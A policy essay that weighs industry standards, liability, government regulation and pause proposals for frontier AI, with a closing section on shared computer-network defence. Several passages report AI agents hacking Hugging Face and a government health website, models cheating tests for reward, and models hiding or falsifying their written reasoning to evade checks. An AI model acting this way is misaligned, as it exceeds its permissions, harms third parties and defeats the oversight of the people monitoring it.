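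Hassabis's independent board and secret tests are meant to prevent this, and they could work if the companies accept them. Responsible companies may accept them, since a rival's carelessness could hurt them too. But a voluntary body can demand only what its members will tolerate. If a strict rule would drive out the least willing company, the others must either weaken the rule or lose the member they most need to restrain. The body would then face the same weakest-link problem, described by Varian, that it was supposed to solve. A legal duty to belong would prevent this, as it does for brokers.

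### Standards as a barrier to rivals

Companies that write the rules can write them to suit themselves. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but disputes who should write them and whose interests they protect. Large companies can easily afford months of testing and a team of auditors, while a small competitor may not be able to.

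Government rules can cause the same trouble. Smaller developers were already unhappy in August because the US government was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board, which would help most small companies.

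However, the exemption could leave dangerous open-weight models untested. The planners of the Standards Authority do not expect Meta or many other developers of such models to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The best open-weight models trail the best public closed ones by only about three months, so a model below a high threshold could be nearly as dangerous as those tested, and its developer could not recall it once people had downloaded it. A low threshold would strengthen Gomez's complaint. Using the large companies' contributions to pay for small developers' tests might ease the conflict, but it would not bring in developers who refuse to take part.

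### Voluntary promises and the law

Industry standards might also displace laws by giving politicians a reason to wait. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another body would solve the problem. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public concern. The Straits Times reports in *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September calling for binding international oversight to replace corporate self-regulation.

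The events of 2026 only partly fit this objection. Khan notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. The plan for an authority without government oversight came after an attempt to create one with government oversight had stalled. According to the accord itself, it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time", and a law could then draw on methods that companies had already tried. The danger is that the government will treat the voluntary version as sufficient. The White House told the three companies to agree among themselves first, which suggests that it might.

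Voluntary promises may have some legal force in the meantime. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the AI companies made their commitments publicly, the commission could punish those that break them. Cato sees this as a way to enforce the commitments without government licences.

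How well this works would depend on the wording of each promise. It is easy to check whether a company has kept a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December, but much harder to prove that its controls were not "robust". A company that worries about being sued can also promise less next time. The commission would usually act after a company had broken its promise, and perhaps after the harm had occurred.

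Cato itself worries that the accord leaves the government's powers undefined. Nobody knows whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, or whether officials might punish a bad audit by blocking the company's models, as they blocked Anthropic's in June. That uncertainty could make companies more careful, but it could also let an administration punish companies it dislikes. The accord also doesn't bind new developers that never signed it. Cato suggests that courts might treat it as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take lawsuits and time.

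## The case for government requirements and liability

Dario Amodei signed the White House accord in September and still supports it, but he also wants Congress to pass laws that would bind every frontier developer. On 30 November he argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Many people who favour government requirements share this worry and want stricter laws than he does.

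### The gaps that promises leave

The accord puts no duty on developers that didn't sign it, and those that did still have to compete. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of frontier AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, which they put down to a desire not to slow progress.

Amodei's own proposals give some idea of how strong this competitive pressure is. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. Competition may not fully explain the difference, since the shorter wait is only a trial. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay alone. But a company that does so falls behind its rivals, and a law would prevent this by making them wait too.

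The public also bears risks that it never accepted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei said last year there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and that the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' plans to Russian roulette. People can't avoid these risks by refusing to use AI, the way they can avoid an airline they distrust.

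Laws have gaps too. A government can regulate companies that operate or sell in its territory, but it has little power over a foreign developer that posts a model's parameters online.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways for the United States to secure frontier AI against theft, misuse and sabotage. From their study of older industries they concluded that a working regime needs four elements:

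- leadership and institutional capacity: a body with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime
- security requirements that tell companies what they must achieve or do
- compliance verification, such as audits, inspections and compulsory reports
- enforcement mechanisms, such as fines, the loss of a licence or public exposure

If one element is weak, fewer companies comply. The White House accord, for example, has no agency in charge and no penalties.

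Under the first option, enforced standards, Congress would set up an institute in the Commerce Department. Developers that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to register it, submit a security plan and admit inspectors. Government experts would try to break into their systems. If a company failed to comply, the institute could fine it or suspend its operations.

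Under the second option, federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that had passed an outside assessment, with stricter rules for more sensitive work. A developer with no interest in federal contracts could ignore the scheme.

Industry certification, the third option, resembles the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A consortium would write the standards, and outside auditors would check members against them. A public register would list those that passed, and the main penalty would be losing the certificate.

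In the fourth option, self-regulation with collaboration, each company chooses its own practices. The government helps by sharing intelligence, working on standards, testing companies' defences and vetting their staff.

Mitch and colleagues rate the options as follows:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | High | High | High |
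| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

No option offers high security at a low burden. In a voluntary scheme, each extra requirement gives companies another reason to stay out. Suppose ten developers each account for a tenth of the total risk. A strict scheme that cuts each member's risk by 80% but attracts only four of them removes 32% of the total. A mild one that cuts it by 30% and attracts all ten removes 30%. If the law made the strict scheme compulsory, it would remove 80%. The voluntary strict scheme may remove less than 32%, because the four developers that join will probably be the ones that were already most careful.

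Compulsion has costs of its own. Besides the burden on small developers, strict rules could slow American companies while foreign rivals carry on.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They found too little public data on companies' security to establish which of the older regimes had worked best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. They also focused mainly on protecting models from people. A regime for models that misbehave on their own would need the same four elements, but its requirements would be harder to write because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model will behave.

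Mitch and colleagues say that government-led regimes may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and that lighter regimes may be enough if it could not.

### What governments already require

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

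California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 aims to escape this dilemma by making companies produce some of that evidence.

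Tam's *United States* reports that New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. State penalties are small. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts their caps at between $1 million and $3 million, whereas a federal draft published in June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or up to $365 million for a violation that continued for a year.

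How a law defines a safety incident matters as much as the fines it sets. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June federal draft with the laws in California and New York. The state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as an injury, but also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control. The federal draft did not require harm, so it could have covered near misses, but it left out deception.

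There is no equivalent federal law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for vetting advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. In practice the government has gone beyond voluntary measures, and later that month it issued an order against Anthropic's models.

The value of any such testing depends on the testers' capacity. Khan writes of OpenAI's similar proposal that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

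Australia announced compulsory rules for frontier AI companies on 10 November, after OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. Companies operating there would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, give independent evaluators access, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that it is still undecided which companies the rules will cover, what counts as an incident, how large the penalties will be and when the duties will begin. The government has not yet published draft legislation.

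### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER and a Senate draft Stan described in September would have overridden some.

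| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in committee; revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

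Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. The centre could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By then, if open-weight models stay only a few months behind the leading models, anyone could probably download one much more capable than today's best.

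A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows how easily a law can leave out the kind of incident it should cover. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

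None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, and in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

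### Who pays when the controls fail

Even a well-enforced law leaves some risk. When a loss occurs, the victims bear it unless the developer, an insurer or the taxpayer compensates them. Liability law determines how much the developer owes, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to take care.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because they can choose the precautions themselves. Liability works poorly when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. Frontier AI companies understand their risks better than officials do, but they could not pay for the largest harms, and victims of those harms are unlikely to sue successfully.

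Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than $200 million on removing the risk. Regulation can require it to spend more, up to the full $5 billion.

Lawmakers have moved in different directions on liability. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and several state legislatures then shifted their focus from liability toward transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. The federal RISE bill of June 2025 would have given developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for information about their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). SAFE would instead make developers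 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Amodei wants developers to remain open to lawsuits even when they have followed the safety rules. OpenAI's blueprint also rejects blanket immunity for severe harms, but Khan notes that it offers only a principle, which someone would have to turn into a standard that courts could apply.

Nuclear power has a more developed liability system. In the 1950s private companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this by channelling claims to the operator, whose cover pays the public even if someone else, such as a supplier of faulty parts, was at fault. After a serious accident the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

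Each large nuclear power plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, or about $15 billion in total across roughly 95 reactors. Liability is capped at the sum of the two, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and operators have never had to contribute beyond the private insurance.

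Because of that second layer, every operator has money at stake in the safety of the worst-run plant. But the cap gives operators less reason to prevent damage above it, because those losses fall on victims or taxpayers. The Act therefore shares out the residual risk without removing it.

A similar scheme for AI would first have to specify who the operator is. This is obvious for a nuclear plant, but the operator of an AI agent could be the developer, the company that built a product on the model, or the customer who gave the agent its instructions. With an open-weight model, it could be anyone. The scheme would also have only a handful of frontier companies to share the cost. If six of them each promised $2 billion, the fund would total $12 billion, and the disaster it was meant for might bankrupt several contributors.

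Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Some specialists do sell AI insurance. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI tools that perform badly.

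Insurers' reluctance is understandable. An insurer can pay one customer's large claim from thousands of other customers' premiums, as long as they don't all claim at once. A flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of simultaneous claims, the same kind of common-cause failure that defeats layered controls. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers could make frontier developers more careful, but probably only if a government required the developers to buy catastrophe cover.

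Insurance cannot compensate the victims of a disaster that leaves no one to pay claims or receive payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies for such risks through the damages they pay for smaller accidents. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident over which victims can sue. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company would face the same expected cost in advance (0.1 × $10 billion = $1 billion).

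This depends on courts estimating probabilities that experts disagree about, and on the company having $10 billion. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages so far above the actual harm. The idea is still useful because it would make near misses expensive while there was time to learn from them.

### Whether governments can do this well

The usual complaint that legislation is slow is fair here. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced FRONTIER with Lori Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow" in September. None of the bills that came out of the June draft had reached the House floor.

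One remedy is for Congress to set the duty and leave the details to others. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports FRONTIER, told Capitol Releases that fixed rules would not work and that government should rely on competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But the June draft would have shielded verifiers from liability, making it harder to hold them accountable. Auditors also usually have a reason to be lenient, and competing for developers' business would strengthen it. Emergency powers are a better answer to slowness, because an official can use them before detailed rules exist.

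The objection that officials know less than the companies is also partly right. California's law allows for this by leaving the design of safety practices to the companies. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could learn how the models work. Khan notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government tester could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from nothing. The government would still have to compete with the companies for staff. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one co-author has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, although another co-author moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

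This movement of staff is one way an industry can capture its regulator, so that the regulator serves the companies it oversees. Companies can also influence a law before it is passed. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Six weeks later Amodei published proposals that included a government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) found them more detailed than those of other large AI companies, but short of the ban on superintelligent AI that some members of Congress want.

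The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a reason to design it carefully, but a weak reason to prefer an industry body, which the companies control from the start. Lawmakers also eventually have to publish their bills, and critics can then challenge the weak clauses.

The more serious danger is that a government will misuse its power. A president who can halt a model could do so to punish a company for its politics or to obtain favours. The sponsors of SAFE promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their best argument is that the government already acts without such limits, as it did against Anthropic in June. A statute could specify what danger justifies an order, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. The July version of FRONTIER, for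 instance, allowed a suspension only for an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Those limits would help only if courts could apply them. A judge can examine evidence that a particular model helps people make weapons. SAFE's power to limit how fast capabilities grow would be harder to review, because researchers have no agreed measure of that growth.

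## The case that the remaining risk is too large to accept

Independent defenders, industry standards and government rules could each make an AI disaster less likely, but all of them would leave some risk. Some people think such risk is tolerable for aircraft but not for the most advanced AI, so they want companies to slow down or stop developing it.

### Why a small risk may be too much

Their argument rests on three premises:

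1. The institutions that made older technologies safe learned from accidents.
2. Some failures of advanced AI could be worldwide or impossible to reverse, and might leave nobody in a position to apply the lesson.
3. A small yearly probability of such a failure accumulates for as long as the danger lasts.

If all three are true, lowering the yearly probability isn't enough, because it only postpones the disaster. If the probability is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% a year, that is about 10% over ten years. The figures here are illustrations, not estimates:

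| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% at first, then a fifth lower each year | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth would be a great achievement, but the total risk would still reach about 10%, though after a century instead of a decade. In the last row, by contrast, the yearly risk keeps shrinking, and the total never exceeds 5%.

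Aviation has been more like the last row, but the first two premises give a reason to doubt that AI would follow the same path. The yearly risk could even rise if more capable models are harder to control. If it started at 1% and grew by a fifth each year, the cumulative risk over ten years would be 23%.

Anyone who wants to slow or stop AI development also needs a fourth premise, that doing so would leave less risk than continuing with better controls.

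### Proposals to slow down or stop

Dario Amodei accepts enough of this argument to want a slowdown. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that much stronger measures would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In mid-August Anthropic still said its most capable models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

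Amodei gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that AI development was not yet fully automatic and would not inevitably become so, but Amodei thought progress had sped up drastically since then. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The damage could probably be repaired, but he expected the potential for damage to keep growing.

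Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Amodei supports voluntary standards alongside legislation because laws take time to pass, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

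Delay alone would postpone the risk, not reduce it, so the plan depends on what researchers do with the time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when using models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can investigate how this behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

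"Pacing" means slowing AI development, not halting it. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. One signatory, Dean W. Ball, says in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. That rate would be slow only compared with what self-improving AI might achieve.

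In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies.

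They worry partly about how companies train and check models. Developers reward a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. Developers also read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If so, the usual checks become less reliable as the models become more dangerous, and the yearly risk may be rising. The sources are anonymous, though, and "many" could be a small share of the two workforces.

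Staff at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that this would not make a model safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports that view, because it involved an unreleased model.

Individual employees have little power to stop the race. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies cannot escape it, because less conscientious people would replace any company that stopped, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). A court order against several companies at once would partly solve this problem.

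Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The nonprofits want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

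The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. To show that they have been harmed themselves, they say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

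Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Matthew Platkin, the lawyer who filed the complaint, wants the court to act before the companies cause "devastating and irreversible harm". The risk of irreversible harm is the best reason for an order in advance, since damages paid afterwards could not repair it. But the judge would have to weigh a disaster that has not happened and decide what makes one model "more capable" than another. An order would also leave today's models in use and would not bind other developers.

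Several states have asked for conditions instead of a freeze. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In October, eight other states asked for an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI could ensure they were aligned with human values.

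### Destructive power in small groups

Even a permanent halt at the leading companies would not remove every danger of this kind. Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that scientific progress in general gives individuals and small groups more power to do both good and harm. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now.

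Nielsen calls the extreme case a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually discover one if science continues under existing institutions, and that AI far more intelligent than humans would make this happen sooner.

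If a recipe for ruin existed, small probabilities would add up across people as well as years. Suppose 10,000 groups could follow the recipe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk would be about 1%. If AI made the recipe easy enough for 100,000 groups, the yearly risk would rise to about 9.5%, even if the chance for each capable group stayed at one in a million.

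Aligning AI with its users' intentions would not prevent this. As Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient system would be very dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

Well-behaved AI systems might protect people from dangerous ones, but they could be at a disadvantage. Defenders have to protect every route to disaster, while an attacker needs only one. A hostile system could also steal money and computers, which a defensive system can't do because it has to obey the law. A new pathogen could spread faster than people could make and distribute a vaccine, and even excellent computer security wouldn't help against it.

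Defenders have advantages too, including open access to money and staff and the cooperation of the authorities. The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs by field, so success in computer security would not guarantee success in biology. But if a loss in any field could be final, defenders need to succeed in every one.

### Which premises the critics reject

Some critics reject the third premise because nobody has measured the yearly probability that is supposed to accumulate. Narayanan and Kapoor think this probability may be zero for catastrophic misalignment. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Giansiracusa sees no cause for concern. Riedl and Giansiracusa both commented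 on Anthropic's June paper before the attack on Hugging Face.

The risk estimates are guesses, but the absence of measurements doesn't show that the risk is small. To keep the total risk below 1% over fifty years, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A few years without a disaster could not establish that it was that low.

Nielsen gives three reasons why convincing evidence of danger from advanced AI may be hard to find. A route to disaster that people can already describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster. And people who work out a detailed route may sensibly keep it to themselves. These are fair points, but people could also use them to excuse a lack of evidence for almost any imagined danger.

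Another reply to the first premise is that institutions can learn from near misses without suffering the disaster itself. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and the attack helped change Amodei's mind. This is encouraging, but near misses help only if dangerous systems fail visibly before they can do irreparable damage, and a model that hid its reasoning well would give fewer warnings.

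Amodei rejects the third premise's assumption that the yearly risk has to stay the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he criticises people who treat building AI like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, better ways of looking inside models and a willingness to hold them back can make the risks very small, though never zero. He also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against dangerous AI.

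If he is right, the risk could follow the last row of the table. But the improvements would have to continue and reach the least careful developer.

Nielsen accepts that defences can change which discoveries are dangerous. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to an immune one, and a missile shield is more useful if it arrives before the missiles. That is a reason to develop defences first, and a slowdown could provide time to do so. But he also thinks there may be recipes for ruin that no defence could stop, in which case the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

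Opponents of a pause reject the fourth premise. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (manton, 2026) points out that a pause could also entrench the leading company, which would keep its revenue while its competitors could not advance.

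The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, opposes slowing recursive self-improvement and wants to make it available to as many people as possible, to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Wider access would help if the main danger is one company or government having too much power, but it could make matters worse if Nielsen is right about small groups.

A pause would also need to cover several countries, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Outside evaluators could check American companies, but China would have to let them in too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,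 but a hotline is far easier to agree on than a limit on development.

Without an international agreement, a long American halt might achieve little, because Chinese developers are close enough behind that they could soon take the lead. Someone could therefore find the remaining risk intolerable and still oppose a halt by one country alone.

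## Whether shared defence made computer networks safer

Computer networks provide almost forty years of evidence on how well separate defenders cope with a changing danger. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that decentralised, voluntary defence has succeeded in computer networks because companies have a strong financial interest in protecting their own systems and customers. It therefore opposes the federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities proposed in President Trump's June executive order.

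The defence of computer networks is partly distributed. Thousands of separate companies and researchers find and fix vulnerabilities, but they rely on a few shared services, several of which the US government founded or pays for.

### Response teams and a common list of flaws

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It got into machines through flaws in common software and by guessing weak passwords. It reached perhaps 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers and slowed many of them until they were useless. Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and wrote fixes within about a day, but many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so the fixes could not reach them.

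Within weeks of the 1988 Morris worm, DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a vulnerability could report it to CERT, which told the software's maker and later warned users. CERT could not make anybody install a fix. The government paid for this coordination, while software makers and network operators paid for the repairs.

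Other countries and companies copied the model. Defenders now had a way to reach one another during an attack, which they had lacked in 1988. It is hard to say how much damage this prevented, because nearly every network could get the same warnings, which leaves no group for comparison.

Security products once used different names for the same flaw, so a company with two scanners might not know whether it had one problem or two. Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, or CVE, has given publicly known vulnerabilities standard identifiers. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs the programme, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps sponsor it, as NIST explains. By September 2025 more than 460 organisations could assign identifiers (CISA, 2025), but the US government has always been the programme's only funder, according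 to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

An identifier lets a company match a warning to its own software and to the right patch, often automatically, but it does not repair anything by itself.

### Private warnings with a deadline

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a vulnerability starts by telling the software's maker in private. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch. If several companies' products contain the flaw, a body such as CERT may help them release their patches together. The details become public when the patch is ready, or when a deadline passes without one. CERT normally waits 45 days, while Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, waits 90.

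Whoever finds a software flaw pays for the search, the software's maker pays for the patch, and users pay to install it. A maker can save money by ignoring a flaw that is still secret, while its customers bear the risk. A deadline for making the flaw public gives the maker a reason to fix it.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and a public vulnerability database and found that disclosing a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If the chance of a patch were 1% a day while flaws were secret, 36% of them would be patched after 45 days, compared with 68% at 2.5% a day. Flaws that become public early may differ from others in ways the records do not capture, but a second dataset gave consistent results.

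Project Zero's own figures offer similar evidence. Makers fixed 93% of the 376 vulnerabilities it reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. These figures have no comparison group, and most of the makers were large companies with capable security teams.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied attacks on decoy computers and found that a patch for a previously unknown vulnerability set off a spike in attacks. Disclosure therefore protects people who patch quickly but adds some risk for those who don't.

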